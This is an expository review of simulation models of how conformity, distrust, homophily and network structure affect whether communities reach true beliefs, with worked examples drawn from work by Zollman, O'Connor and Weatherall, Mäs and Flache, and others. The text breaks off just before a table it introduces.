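Experiments partly support the idea that people conform less when being wrong matters more. Payment reduced conformity in Franzen and Mader's study but left most of it in place. In a 1996 experiment by Baron, Vandello and Brunsman, people conformed less on easy tasks when the task was important and correct answers earned money. On hard tasks, the same conditions made them conform more, presumably because they were unsure and hoped the others knew better. Higher stakes may therefore not reduce conformity when people can't judge the answer for themselves.

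The historical cases are weaker evidence than the experiments. As Weatherall and O'Connor acknowledge, nobody can be sure that conformity was the cause. Semmelweis's theory conflicted with what doctors then believed about disease, and they may have been too confident in those beliefs for his figures to change their minds. They may also have discounted his data because they thought he was a quack.

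### When following the majority helps

Conformity can also make a group more accurate. In *Social structure and the effects of conformity*, Zollman (2010) studied agents who receive private evidence once, at the start, and announce which of two beliefs they favour. In each later round, every agent adopts the belief most of its neighbours hold.

Condorcet's jury theorem (1785) shows that a majority is more reliable than an individual if each opinion is more likely than not to be right and people formed their opinions independently. Someone who is right 60% of the time and switches to the majority view of nine equally reliable neighbours will be right about 73% of the time. With 99 neighbours, the figure is about 98%. Following the majority gives these agents a rough way to pool their evidence, which they cannot otherwise share.

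A majority can also be less reliable than a single neighbour. If each of nine neighbours has only a 40% chance of being right, the majority is right about 27% of the time. A new and surprising practice such as hand washing starts out in roughly this position because most people doubt it.

How well the pooling works depends on the network. Zollman notes in his later survey that groups with few links often keep a mixture of views. If all members are equally well informed, the majority is most reliable when everyone has the same number of contacts. If some members are better informed, they should have more contacts. According to the 2010 paper, some ways of reducing conformity don't help, even where conformity does harm.

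A similar benefit occasionally appears in Weatherall and O'Connor's model. Suppose three agents are in a line and only the left one favours B. Once its results have persuaded the middle agent to use B, the right one may conform before it has seen enough data to be convinced. In cycles, conformity could cut the time until everyone used B by a quarter or more, while hardly changing how often the group reached that point. But these agents can see each other's data, so they don't need to imitate one another to pool it, and overall conformity does more harm than good.

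Following the majority pools evidence only if the people in the majority have some. In *Modelling Opinion Dynamics at Scale with Deep MARL*, Seier, Kaplowitz and colleagues (2026) trained simulated agents by rewarding them for stating the truth and for agreeing with their neighbours. As in Zollman's model, the agents received private evidence only at the start. Their networks were based on real ones: 1,000 members of the machine-learning community on Bluesky, 475 accounts in a network of the US Congress on Twitter, and 37 Hadza hunter-gatherers in Tanzania.

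In the two social media networks, strong conformity made the group much less accurate, and more agents stated the opposite of what they believed. In the Hadza network, some conformity increased the number of correct statements midway through a run. Agents there could abstain, and the penalty for a wrong answer was twice the reward for a right one, so uncertain agents who cared only about the truth stayed silent. Wanting to agree with others led uncertain agents to give an opinion.

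Every Hadza agent had private evidence, but only 14% of the Bluesky agents and 8% of the Congress agents did. Seier and colleagues suggest that conformists with no evidence spoke up at once and drowned out those who had some. The size and shape of the larger networks also contributed. A model in which agents gave conformity 80% of the weight best matched real Bluesky users' pattern of attention. That is indirect evidence of how conformist people are, and the model did not reproduce the pattern in Congress.

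### Does the truth win in the end?

Mohseni and Williams (2019), in *Truth and Conformity on Networks*, reach a more hopeful conclusion about the long run. Their agents want to know which of two states of the world is the true one. In each round one agent, chosen at random, receives a new piece of private evidence and makes a public statement. The agent's payoff for stating x is

αP(x) + (1 − α)N(x)

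where P(x) is its credence in x, N(x) is the share of its neighbours who currently say x, and α is the weight it gives to the truth. The whole network hears the statement. Listeners don't know the speaker's α or see the evidence, but they know how common conformism is and what the speaker's neighbours have said, and they discount the statement accordingly.

Mohseni and Williams prove that a community whose members want to act like their neighbours will, with probability 1, come to believe the truth and to state it, whatever the network. The proof requires that evidence can in principle be strong enough to overcome any doubt short of certainty, and that some agents may care almost entirely about the truth. Every statement then carries at least a little information, and enough statements will settle the question. The proof gives no limit on how long this takes.

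Weatherall and O'Connor's groups, by contrast, can use the worse option for ever. The assumptions of the three models explain the difference.

| | Weatherall and O'Connor | Zollman | Mohseni and Williams |
|---|---|---|---|
| When evidence arrives | Every round, but on B only if somebody uses B | Once, at the start | Every round, whatever agents say |
| What agents learn from others | Their data | Their opinions | Their opinions |
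| How they interpret it | At face value | Each neighbour counts equally | They allow for conformity |
| Effect of conformity | Can stop the evidence for good | Often makes the group more accurate | Slows learning but doesn't prevent it |

The most important assumption is about what conformity changes: in Mohseni and Williams's model it changes only what agents say, while in Weatherall and O'Connor's it changes what they do, and so what anyone can find out. A doctor who praises the old treatment in public can still learn about the new one by prescribing it in private, but she loses that source of evidence if she stops prescribing it. The hopeful result therefore applies to a community only if social pressure leaves its members free to investigate, or if evidence reaches them in some other way.

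### Which statements carry information

Even when truth wins in the end, conformity affects how much listeners can learn from each statement. From the payoffs above, an agent states x only if

α(2P(x) − 1) + (1 − α)(2N(x) − 1) > 0

A speaker with α = 0.8 cares mostly about the truth. If all their neighbours say x, the speaker will say it too whenever their credence in x is above 0.375, and so will sometimes endorse a claim the speaker considers probably false. If none of the neighbours say x, the speaker will say it only if their credence is above 0.625. A speaker with α of 0.5 or less would never contradict unanimous neighbours, however strong the evidence.

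The most informative single statement is therefore one that contradicts all the speaker's neighbours. It shows listeners that the speaker cares about the truth and has strong evidence. Such statements are rare, because a speaker whose neighbours all agree usually agrees with them too. Listeners then learn very little, since a believer and a conformist would have said the same thing.

On average, listeners learn most from people whose neighbours are evenly divided, because the pressures to conform cancel and even a strong conformist says what he or she thinks is more likely. Mohseni and Williams proved the claim about lone dissent and checked the claim about averages by computation, for a range of assumptions about the evidence and how conformist people are.

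The best network depends on how divided the community already is. When opinion is evenly split, everyone in a large complete network has evenly split neighbours, and no network is more informative. When the community is near consensus, a cycle, in which each person has two neighbours, does better. If 10% of a large group dissent and are scattered at random, 18% of the people in a cycle have one neighbour who dissents and one who doesn't, so they can speak freely, whereas everyone in a complete network faces a majority of nine to one.

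The star, in which the outer agents are linked only to a central one, is the least informative network in both situations. Each outer agent has only one neighbour, so it never sees its neighbours disagree. In simulations of 100 turns with up to 20 agents, the cycle was also the best of the standard networks at producing true beliefs, and the star was the worst.

Mohseni and Williams conjecture that when people want to conform, a community would communicate more honestly with fewer links and less dominant central figures, as long as everyone remained connected. Zollman's bandit simulations also favoured sparse networks, but because such networks limited the spread of misleading results. With conformity, the benefit comes from having neighbours who disagree with one another. A community could get this benefit without cutting any links by making sure its members regularly dealt with people on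 both sides of a question.

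## What happens when people distrust evidence from those who disagree?

Conformity does harm by stopping people from testing an option they privately favour. But even when people act on their real beliefs and share every result, their community can go wrong if they doubt the results of those who disagree with them. Scientists often have good reason for such doubts. Few would accept a known quack's data without question, for example. When the quality of someone's work is hard to see, people often judge it by whether that person's conclusions seem right.

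In O'Connor and Weatherall's version of the basic bandit model, agents distrust evidence from those who disagree with them. Option A works half the time, and option B works more often. Every agent sees all the data, the data are honest, and everyone wants to find the better option. The group always ends up agreeing in the basic model, but with distrust added, it can polarize permanently into agents who are almost certain that B is better and agents who keep using A.

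### How an agent discounts a report

Bayes' rule, as the earlier models used it, treats every report as certain. Jeffrey's rule, named after the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, allows for evidence that may not be real. If a colleague reports evidence E, the listener's new credence in the hypothesis H that B is better is

P_new(H) = P(H | E) × P_new(E) + P(H | not E) × P_new(not E)

The listener works out what to believe if the report is true and what to believe if it is false, then averages the two according to how believable the report is. In the main version of the model, that depends on the gap *d* between the two agents' credences and on the mistrust multiplier *m*, which sets how fast trust falls as the gap grows:

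P_new(E) = 1 − min(1, dm) × (1 − P(E))

Here P(E) is the probability the listener gave to the evidence before hearing the report. If the two agents agree exactly, the listener treats the report as certain. Once dm reaches 1, the evidence seems only as likely as it did before anyone spoke, so the report has no effect. Putting the second formula into the first gives a simpler one, which holds while dm is no more than 1:

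new credence = (1 − dm) × (credence if taken at face value) + dm × (old credence)

The listener therefore moves only part of the way towards the credence the data would justify. With m = 2, the listener moves 80% of the way if the gap between the two agents' credences is 0.1, 40% if it is 0.3, and not at all if it is 0.5 or more.

This distrust differs from confirmation bias because it depends on who reports the data, not on what the data show. A sceptic of B discounts a believer's results as heavily when they count against B as when they support it.

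### How disagreement erodes trust

O'Connor and Weatherall give an example with two agents, whose credences in B are 0.6 and 0.3. The first tries B ten times, sees seven successes and moves to 0.88, as worked out earlier. If the second agent took the same data at face value, it would move to about 0.68 and start using B. With m = 2, it moves only 40% of that distance, to 0.45, and stays with A. With m = 1, it would move to 0.57 and start using B.

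The gap between them has grown from 0.3 to 0.43, so the second agent will trust the next report even less. If the first agent's next ten trials produce six successes, the first agent rises to 0.94. The second agent would move to 0.65 if it fully trusted those results, but with m = 2 it reaches only 0.48.

That sceptic may still be persuaded, but one who started at 0.2 probably would not. B's original seven successes would raise this agent's belief only to 0.27 and its colleague's to 0.88, widening the gap between them to 0.61. With m = 2, the agent would then ignore the colleague's reports unless the colleague's results turned bad enough to narrow the gap.

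A split lasts only if there are sceptics whom the believers can't influence. These sceptics use A, which gives them no new information, and ignore the people who have data on B. Believers who are nearly certain can influence only agents with credences above about 1 − 1/m, which is 0.09 when m is 1.1 and 0.33 when m is 1.5. When m is 2 or more, anyone who still prefers A after all the believers have become nearly certain will never change their mind.

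### How often communities split

O'Connor and Weatherall simulated groups of 2 to 20 agents with values of m from 0 to 3, running each combination of settings 1,000 times. In the version where agents ignore distrusted data, 10% of runs across all settings ended in false consensus, 40% in true consensus and 50% in polarization. They warn against taking these averages too seriously, because a different choice of settings would change them. They count a run as polarized even if only one agent holds out, so larger groups polarize slightly more often because they are more likely to contain such an agent.

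Communities split less often when B was much better than A, because strong evidence raised credences quickly. But if trust was low enough, almost every community polarized even then. The share of agents who ended up with the false belief also rose with the level of mistrust, m.

When m is 1 or less, permanent splits do not occur, because everyone gives at least a little weight to everyone else's evidence. But mild mistrust still slows agreement. At m = 1, communities took two to three times as long on average to agree as they did with full trust, and some members could remain suspicious of an emerging consensus for a long time.

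O'Connor and Weatherall got similar results with other formulas for trust, as long as people completely ignored reports from those they disagreed with strongly enough. If trust falls as disagreement grows but never reaches zero, the community eventually agrees, although this may take so long that the split is permanent in practice.

In a second version of the model, agents treat a distrusted colleague's report as a reason to believe the opposite, which O'Connor and Weatherall call anti-updating. Suppose a colleague with a credence of 0.9 reports seven successes in ten trials to an agent with a credence of 0.1. Taken at face value, the report would raise the agent's credence to 0.36. With m = 2, the agent instead concludes that the reported result did not happen, and its credence falls to about 0.08.

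Anti-updating made polarization slightly more common and usually left more agents with the false belief. Some sceptics could have learned from their own results or from moderate colleagues, but evidence from the most confident believers made them more sceptical. The two camps also ended up further apart, with credences above 0.99 or below 0.01. O'Connor and Weatherall compare this to Cook and Lewandowsky's finding that conservatives became more sceptical about climate change when they learned of the scientific consensus on it.

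### The dispute over chronic Lyme disease

O'Connor and Weatherall's main example is the dispute over chronic Lyme disease. In the mid-1970s the rheumatologist Allen Steere identified a new illness among people in and around Lyme, Connecticut, who had joint pain, extreme fatigue and other symptoms. Researchers traced it to a bacterium carried by ticks, and antibiotics often helped dramatically. In the early 1990s Steere began to worry that doctors were diagnosing Lyme disease too readily and harming people with antibiotics they did not need. Patients soon began sending him death threats.

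Thousands of patients, and the doctors who treat them, believe that Lyme infection can survive a short course of antibiotics and that long courses help. They cite studies in which macaques and other animals still tested positive after intensive treatment. Most physicians instead attribute the patients' symptoms to damage from an earlier infection or to other conditions, such as fibromyalgia. They cite randomised trials in which long courses brought no benefit, and point out that many of the patients do not test positive for Lyme.

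O'Connor and Weatherall (2018) noted that both sides wanted to help patients and could read the same studies, yet each dismissed the other's evidence. Establishment physicians regarded their opponents as quacks, and the opponents thought industry interests had biased Steere and his collaborators. The model shows how this split could arise without any bad researchers or corrupt motives.

However, the model fits the Lyme dispute only loosely. In the model, a permanent split is possible only if the disputed option, B, is better. If B were worse, its users would see it fail and give it up, since agents always trust their own results. Doctors who prescribe long courses of antibiotics get much less clear feedback, because a patient may improve for other reasons. The sceptics in the Lyme dispute can also point to trials of the treatment they doubt, whereas the model's sceptics never test B. Each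 side also accuses the other of incompetence or bias, which may cause the disagreement as well as result from it.

O'Connor and Weatherall suggest that a neutral group, perhaps convened by the US National Science Foundation, could review the evidence. In the model, an agent with an intermediate credence can still influence a sceptic who ignores the most confident believers. With m = 2, an agent with a credence of 0.3 ignores a colleague at 0.99 but gives some weight to one at 0.6. Real reviewers would have to keep the trust of both sides after reaching a conclusion.

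### Why unrelated beliefs come to travel together

Americans who reject climate science also tend to think that widespread gun ownership carries few risks, though neither belief supports the other. Weatherall and O'Connor (2018), in *Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization*, show that distrust can link beliefs even when they have no common cause. People often explain such links by an underlying ideology or personality trait. The cognitive scientist George Lakoff, for example, traces conservative and progressive positions to two pictures of government, as a strict father and as a nurturing parent.

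Their agents face two unrelated bandit problems at once and judge one another by their answers to both. If two agents' credences differ by *x* on the first question and *y* on the second, the gap between them is

d = √(x² + y²)

Suppose two agents' beliefs differ by 0.3 on one question and 0.4 on another. The combined gap is 0.5, so with m = 2 the agents ignore each other on both questions. If they had judged each question separately, they would have gone 40% of the way towards accepting each other's data on the first and 20% on the second. Agents who roughly agree on both questions keep learning from each other about both, and their beliefs develop together.

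At the end of each run, Weatherall and O'Connor recorded which agents were right about each of two questions and measured how strongly the two sets of answers were correlated. They ignored the direction of the correlation, because two camps are equally factional whether one is right about both questions and the other wrong about both, or each is right about a different question. The correlation was always stronger than in simulations where agents judged each question separately. With three questions, it was also stronger than in such simulations, but usually by a smaller margin.

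Having more questions also made polarization more likely. The maximum gap between two agents' credences is 1 on one question, 1.41 on two, and 1.73 on three, so agents are more likely to find one another untrustworthy when there are more questions.

In another set of simulations, half the agents started out certain of one answer to a first question, and the other half were certain of the opposite answer. When a new question came up, disagreement about it tended to follow the old division. Weatherall and O'Connor point out that the first "belief" could just as well be membership of a political party, since its content doesn't affect the result. Which side adopts which new belief is random, so there may be no deeper reason why a group's beliefs go together.

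Very high mistrust weakened the measured correlation because the community split into four camps, one for each combination of answers, and each camp distrusted the other three. In the simulations with an existing division, the share of agents who were wrong about the new question approached one half.

Weatherall and O'Connor present this as a how-possibly model, which shows that an outcome can arise under stated conditions but not that it actually does. They accept that ideology may also play a part. They cite some evidence for assuming that disagreement on one subject reduces trust on another. In 2019, Marks and colleagues found that people were less likely to trust someone with a good record on an unrelated task if they thought that person's politics differed from their own.

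The result also depends on how people combine their agreements and disagreements across subjects when deciding whom to trust. If they judged others by the subject on which they agreed most, each new subject would give them another chance to agree, so discussing more subjects could increase trust and help the community reach the truth.

### A replication for LessWrong readers

The model has attracted interest on LessWrong, an online forum where people have long debated AI risk. Zack Davis (2020), in *Comment on “Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization”*, rebuilt the three-question version in Python for the forum's readers, because the paper seemed to have come without its code. In one run, 200 agents with m = 2 did 20 rounds of experiments with 50 trials each, and B had a 51% chance of success on each trial. Some agents found the truth about all three questions, while others settled into factions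 that were each wrong about at least one.

Davis did not see why the trust formula included the prior probability of the evidence and left it out, guessing that this would not affect the main lesson. The omission changes nothing, because substituting the formula into Jeffrey's rule cancels that probability and leaves the simpler equation given above, which Davis used. The replication therefore applies the same rule as Weatherall and O'Connor's version without anti-updating.

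Weatherall and O'Connor describe the agents' distrust as defensible for an individual but harmful to the group. Davis replied that the distrust is a mistake, because the agents assume that people who disagree with them produce misleading evidence, and in this model nobody does. On this view, the harm comes from trusting people more or less than they deserve. That diagnosis is right about the model, where agents should never discount anyone's evidence. It is less useful as advice, because real people often can't tell how trustworthy a source is, which is why they look at its beliefs.

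One reader of Davis's article suggested that if people shade their reports towards what they already believe, discounting those reports might work better than believing them all. Everyone in a credulous community could end up wrong, they argued, while a divided one would at least include some people who were right. The reader who selected the article for wider attention doubted that the model's mechanism was the main reason real factions form. In May 2026, a LessWrong post about motivated reasoning in AI risk theory linked to the article, so some people in these debates now consider the model when they think about their own possible errors.

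### Are the agents reasonable?

Another of Davis's readers noticed that the agents' conclusions depend on the order in which they hear the evidence. Suppose three colleagues all have a credence of 0.51 and m is 2. One reports seven successes in ten trials of B and another reports three in ten. Together the reports cancel out, so the third colleague should stay at 0.51.

But if the third colleague hears the good report first, its credence jumps to 0.84. It then disagrees so sharply with the source of the bad report that it discounts that report by about two thirds, and it ends up at 0.73. If it hears the bad report first, it ends up at 0.28. It therefore uses B in the first case and A in the second, even though the evidence is the same. Perfectly rational agents would reach the same conclusion in either order.

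This objection limits what we can conclude from the model about rationality, but it does not show that polarization depends on agents receiving reports in one particular order. Wu (2023), in *Those Who Know Better*, used Jeffrey's rule in a related model, had agents take reports in a random order, and found no sign that the order affected the general results. O'Connor and Weatherall never claimed that their agents were fully rational, only that their behavior was reasonable in some way. The objection is a bigger problem for the claim, in the paper on factions, that factions can form even among "highly rational actors".

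People may also polarize over shared data without doubting anyone's honesty. *Scientific Disagreements and the Diagnosticity of Evidence* models scientists who share all their results but whose background assumptions lead them to disagree about how strongly those results count for or against a hypothesis. This disagreement does not always lead to polarization, but polarization becomes more likely as the scientists share more data.

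### When distrust protects a community

Every agent in O'Connor and Weatherall's model is honest and competent, so ignoring anybody wastes good data. Real communities can contain people who set out to mislead them. In 1954 the leading US tobacco companies set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, supposedly to study the effects of smoking on health. It selectively shared misleading results, and researchers who gave those results full weight would have ended up with less accurate beliefs.

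O'Connor and Weatherall describe two models in which selective trust helps. In Holman and Bruner's model with biased agents, honest agents do better if they can give less weight to a source whose data seem very unlikely given their own beliefs. This can still divide the community, because agents already influenced by the biased source will find more of its data plausible. In a model by Barrett, Mohseni and Skyrms, agents learn from experience whom to consult, and the group usually becomes much more accurate.

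O'Connor and Weatherall argue that it would be safer to distrust sources whose results consistently differ from most other people's. Weatherall's 2025 lecture, *Polarization and Factionalization*, again recommended using statistical grounds where distrust is necessary. Sceptics who followed this rule in the bandit model would find that the believers' results agreed with one another and would have no reason to ignore those results. Applying the rule takes more data than judging people by their opinions, however, and it would fail if most sources shared the same flaw.

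Distrust can even help a community of honest people if it preserves transient diversity, so that people keep testing rival options for longer. Weatherall and O'Connor found a small sign of this when they simulated communities with an existing division. Raising m from 0 to about 0.7 slightly increased the number of true beliefs, probably because the agents learned more slowly and were less likely to abandon B too soon.

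The benefit is clearer when distrust follows social identity instead of opinion. In some simulations, two groups in a complete network each give somewhat less weight to the other's data. This moderate distrust produced more accurate communities than full trust, especially when the groups were about the same size. Moderate distrust stopped one misleading batch of data from persuading everyone at once. Near-total distrust was worse than full trust, and distrust brought little benefit in sparse networks, where bad results already spread slowly.

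These groups can eventually agree because their distrust does not grow when they disagree, so each side keeps learning a little from the other. In O'Connor and Weatherall's model, distrust depends on belief, so disagreement reduces trust, and the lower trust preserves the disagreement. Fazelpour and Rubin (2022), in *Diversity and homophily in social networks*, likewise find that the effect of favouring similar people depends on the kind of similarity and on what it influences.

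In a model by Wu, a dominant group ignores a marginalised group's results, but the marginalised group uses results from both groups. In all but the easiest problems, the marginalised group did better than a community in which everyone listened to everyone, because the dominant group was slower to abandon B after bad early results. But the community as a whole reached the truth less often and more slowly, and sometimes only the marginalised group found it.

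Wu also simulated a dominant group that discounted but did not completely ignore the other group's data. The two groups always ended up agreeing, though more slowly than with full trust. They were sometimes right more often than a fully trusting community and sometimes less often. Wu does not recommend even this milder distrust as a way to improve accuracy, because it denies people the credit they deserve as sources of knowledge. If the marginalised group responded by withholding its results, the community would also lose whatever accuracy it had gained.

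The marginalised group's advantage depends on its access to the dominant group's data. In a *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium* commentary on the model, Zollman points out that a group shut out of education may not have that access. Its members could then be both ignored and badly informed, and the model would give no reason to expect their beliefs to be more accurate than the dominant group's.

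## How do like-minded clusters form, and does clustering itself do harm?

In the models so far, the modeller decides who hears from whom. O'Connor and Weatherall's distrustful agents discount some of their colleagues' results, but they keep seeing results from the same colleagues. Real people also choose whom they talk to, and they tend to choose people like themselves, which sociologists call homophily. The network therefore affects their beliefs and is also affected by them.

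### Copying neighbours who are already similar

Axelrod (1997), in *The Dissemination of Culture*, gave each agent a fixed site and a list of cultural features, which could stand for things like language or dress. In the basic version, agents fill a ten-by-ten grid, and each has five features, with ten possible traits per feature. Each step runs as follows.

1. The computer picks an agent at random and then one of its immediate neighbours.
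2. They interact with a probability equal to the share of features on which they already match.
3. If they interact, the agent copies the neighbour on one feature where they differ.

Two agents who match on two features out of five interact 40% of the time. If one then copies another feature from the other, the figure rises to 60%. Two who match on nothing never interact. The agents' positions are fixed, but which of them can interact changes as their features change.

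Agents in the simulation can only become more alike, but they can still end up in separate cultures. In one run from *Model 10*, a tutorial that rebuilds the simulation, 97 agents shared one culture after 100,000 steps and three agents near a corner shared another. The two cultures differed on all five features, so neither could influence the other again. *Axelrod's model of dissemination of culture* explains that every run eventually stops, once all neighbours are either identical or completely different. Axelrod found fewer separate cultures when agents had more features, which gives neighbours more chances to have something in common. He found more separate cultures when each feature had more possible traits.

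This diversity is fragile because, if traits occasionally change at random, two cultures with nothing in common will eventually match on something by accident, and copying can start again. Flache and Macy (2011), in *Local Convergence and Global Diversity*, made diversity much more robust by letting several neighbours influence an agent at once, so that an agent that deviates alone tends to return to the local norm. They conclude that cultures may stay different because groups discourage experiment and innovation.

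### Averaging only with people nearby

Opinions are often a matter of degree. *Opinion Dynamics and Bounded Confidence Models, Analysis, and Simulation* (Hegselmann and Krause, 2002) represents each opinion as a number from 0 to 1. In every round, each person ignores opinions more than a distance ε from their own and moves to the average of the rest, including their own.

Suppose four people give a claim credences of 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.8, and ε, the largest difference at which people still listen to each other, is 0.25. The first two listen to each other and move to 0.2, and the other two do the same and move to 0.7. The pairs are now 0.5 apart, which is twice ε, so nobody moves again. If ε had been 0.3, the two people in the middle would have listened to each other, and all four would have agreed on 0.45 after four rounds.

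Hegselmann and Krause show that a group of up to four people reaches consensus if and only if no two adjacent opinions start more than ε apart. Larger groups can meet this condition and still split into separate clusters. The table tracks the opinions of six people, evenly spaced at the start, with ε = 0.2.

| Round | Opinions | Gap in the middle |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0.20, 0.40, 0.60, 0.80, 1 | 0.20 |
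| 4 | 0.23, 0.29, 0.42, 0.58, 0.71, 0.77 | 0.16 |
| 5 | 0.31, 0.31, 0.38, 0.62, 0.69, 0.69 | 0.24 |
| 6 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33, 0.67, 0.67, 0.67 | 0.33 |

People at the extremes have neighbours on one side only, so they move inwards and bunch together. By round 4 the person at 0.42 can hear two people below and only one above, so they move down, while the person at 0.58 moves up. This breaks the last link between the halves, even though everyone has only moved towards people they listened to.

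In simulations with 625 people, one run with ε = 0.01 left 38 separate opinions, one with ε = 0.15 left two camps, and one with ε = 0.25 ended in consensus. But separate camps last only if ε is an absolute limit on who can influence whom. Mäs and Flache (2013), in *Differentiation without Distancing. Explaining Bi-Polarization of Opinions without Negative Influence*, gave people a 1% chance of being influenced by someone outside their range. Clusters still formed, but they eventually merged.

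How long such a merger takes depends on what share of people's contact is with the other group. Golub and Jackson (2012), in *How Homophily Affects the Speed of Learning and Best-Response Dynamics*, studied people who repeatedly average their contacts' opinions on a fixed network. Homophily slowed agreement, while the number of links made almost no difference. In a simple case with two equal groups, everyone gives a share *s* of the weight to their own group and the rest to the other. Each round then multiplies the gap between the groups' average opinions by 2*s* − 1. With *s* = 0.6, the gap falls below 1% of its original size in 3 rounds. With *s* = 0.9 it takes 21 rounds, and with *s* = 0.99 it takes 228. Doubling everyone's contacts changes none of these figures if the proportions stay the same. The number of links matters more than homophily when a piece of news simply passes from person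 to person, because the news needs only one link to cross between groups.

### Exchanging arguments

When people average their opinions, nobody can end up with a more extreme view than the most extreme person started with. Yet discussion among people who lean the same way often makes them lean further. Mäs and Flache explain this with a model in which people exchange arguments.

In their model, each agent remembers a few arguments from a fixed stock for and against a claim. An agent's opinion is the average of the arguments it remembers, where arguments for the claim count as +1 and arguments against it count as −1. Agents prefer partners with similar opinions, and a parameter *h* sets how strong that preference is. With *h* = 3, an agent is 8 times as likely to pick a given partner with an identical opinion as a given partner whose opinion is half the scale away. With *h* = 9, it is 512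 times as likely. The partner passes on one of its arguments at random, and the agent forgets the argument it heard least recently.

Mäs and Flache started one run with 100 agents who all held the same neutral opinion. Each agent had five arguments for the claim and five against, and the agents differed only in which arguments they had. Some happened to hear an extra argument for the claim and began to lean that way. With *h* = 9, they then talked mostly to others who leaned the same way and heard more arguments on that side. After about 30,000 conversations, nearly everyone belonged to one of two similar-sized camps at opposite ends of the scale, though no agent had disliked another or tried to be different.

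Groups split only when homophily was strong. In groups of 20, with 500 runs at each setting, every run with *h* below 3 ended in consensus, and only one run split at *h* = 3. Splits became more common at higher values of *h*. Mäs and Flache also ran a discussion experiment with 96 people and report that exchanging arguments can drive groups apart even when people have no wish to differ from their opponents.

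A complete split is stable in this model because people at opposite extremes never choose each other. Once the split is complete, everyone in a camp remembers the same few arguments, so the camp as a whole knows no more than any one member does.

### Does clustering make a group less accurate?

None of these models has a right answer for agents to find. Hahn, Hansen and Olsson (2020), in *Truth tracking performance of social networks*, instead simulated groups that start undecided about a claim and try to find out whether it is true. Agents can consult outside sources and each other, and they have degrees of both belief and trust. Across a wide range of networks, the average number of contacts and the amount of clustering accounted for 96% of the variation in how well groups did. Groups with more contacts per agent or more clustering did worse, and were more likely to get stuck, wholly or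 partly, on a false opinion.

The 96% figure is the share of the difference in reliability that the two properties explain, not the size of the harm. If the best networks were right 95% of the time and the worst 93%, the two properties could still explain nearly all of that difference. But less clustering also went with greater reliability in Zollman's six-agent networks. *Ignorance in Social Networks* (2023) reports that ignorance lasts longer in some networks than in others with the same connectivity, so the number of links alone doesn't determine how long ignorance lasts.

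Repetition is one plausible reason. If Ann tells Bob and Carol about a result, and all three tell Dan, Dan hears about one result three times. Suppose the result is 1.5 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. It should raise Dan's confidence in the claim from 0.5 to 0.6, but if he treats the three reports as three separate results, he will reach 0.77. This fits Angere and Olsson's finding that density can help when agents don't recycle old information. Repetition also makes clusters good at spreading habits. *Enhancing the Cohesion and Influence of Minority Opinions Through Clustering* describes an experiment by Damon Centola in which a health behaviour spread better through a clustered online network than through a random one, because people heard about it from several contacts.

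Other models are more favorable to clustering. In *The Spread of Beliefs in Partially Modularized Communities*, Goldstone, Dubova and colleagues (2023) simulated 200 agents choosing among ten opinions of different value. By default, the agents were divided into four communities. Two members of the same community had a 12% chance of being linked, compared with 0.4% for members of different communities, so each agent had on average about six contacts inside its community and fewer than one outside. An outsider's opinion counted a tenth as much as an insider's. Agents could see exactly how valuable each contact's opinion was, but they chose with some randomness. Goldstone and colleagues ran each combination of settings 50 times, for 20 rounds each time.

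With few outside links, communities often settled on different opinions, and a whole community could keep a worse one even after some members had met a better one. The effect of adding outside links depended on how agents weighed what they heard. Suppose nine contacts hold an opinion worth 1 and three hold an opinion worth 2. An agent who adds up the values favours the popular opinion, 9 to 6, while an agent who averages them favours the better one, 2 to 1. More outside links modestly improved results for agents who added but made them much worse for agents who averaged. Averaging agents ignored popularity and chose partly at random, so when they met too many opinions, no good one could spread and last.

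Groups also did better when Goldstone and colleagues divided the same 200 agents into more communities. But going from two communities to twelve cut each agent's contacts from about twelve to fewer than three. The improvement could come from having fewer contacts, whichever community they belong to, so it isn't clear evidence in favour of insularity. Goldstone and colleagues call the model too simple to support firm advice.

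*Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance* (Barkoczi and Galesic, 2016) also found that the best network depends on how people learn. Well-connected networks did better when members copied the most common solution among their contacts, and poorly connected ones did better when members copied the contact with the best result. In both studies, people who judged an option by how many others had chosen it gained from wider contact, while people who judged it by its quality could do better with less. However, people in both studies could see how good an option was, which scientific communities often can't.

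### Copying theories that look successful

Louis and Dubova (2026), in *Nothing Deceives Like Success*, removed that advantage. Their simulated scientists collect data about an artificial world and fit theories, which are small neural networks, to the data. The scientists can see how well a theory fits the data they have, and Louis and Dubova can also see how well it predicts the rest of the world. Each of the 2,301 simulations had 20 to 200 scientists and ran for 300 rounds.

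No scientist belongs to a community at the start. Scientists whose theories fit poorly are the most likely to copy, and they tend to copy from those whose theories appear to fit well. The strength of this preference, called success bias, varies between simulations, as does the strength of a separate preference for copying members of one's own community. The copier takes over part of the other scientist's theory, much as a researcher might borrow an equation. Each act of copying creates a link, and every five rounds an algorithm sorts the scientists into communities according to who has copied whom.

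In a pair of example runs, scientists moved freely between communities when success bias was weak. When it was strong, there were fewer and more stable communities, and most copying was from the most successful one. One run of each kind can only illustrate the pattern. The effects on theories come from the full set of simulations:

| With stronger success bias | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Quality of the best theories | −0.57 |
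| Average quality | −0.05 |
| Quality of the worst theories | +0.36 |

Copying apparent success got rid of bad theories but made excellent ones rarer. It also made colleagues' theories more alike. In the simulations with the strongest success bias, the predictions of two scientists in the same community typically differed by about a quarter as much as in those with the weakest.

Louis and Dubova also checked whether the scientists who were copied most had better theories. The more flexible the theories were, the weaker the link between influence and quality, and at the highest level of flexibility no link was detectable. A flexible theory can fit the accidents in a small data set, so it looks good to colleagues but then predicts badly. This matters most in communities that eagerly copy apparent success, because they spread the mistake.

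The simulated scientists would not notice the problem by watching their own results. Optimising the social settings to make theories look as successful as possible led to strong success bias and maximum flexibility. The resulting groups ranked at the 81st percentile for apparent success but only the 32nd for actual success. The optimisation did not clearly favour copying either insiders or outsiders. Louis and Dubova therefore show that copying what looks good does harm, but not that belonging to a community adds to it. Everyone in a given simulation also follows the same copying strategy, whereas a real field might contain some people who copy and others who explore.

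Choosing advisers by their record can also harm a group's performance. In *Emergence of opinion leaders in reference networks*, agents follow the majority of the people they consult and replace those who perform badly. The stricter they were about dropping advisers, the worse the group did in the long run, although agents who consulted nobody did worst on average. Strict agents end up consulting the same few high performers, so a majority vote may reflect little independent judgement.

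### Did they agree before they joined?

An outsider who finds ten people in close contact and complete agreement can't tell from the network whether they sought one another out because they already agreed or came to agree after they met. The difference affects how strong their agreement is as evidence.

Suppose each favourable result multiplies the odds on a claim by 1.5, and each unfavourable one divides them by 1.5. The table gives four possible histories of the ten believers.

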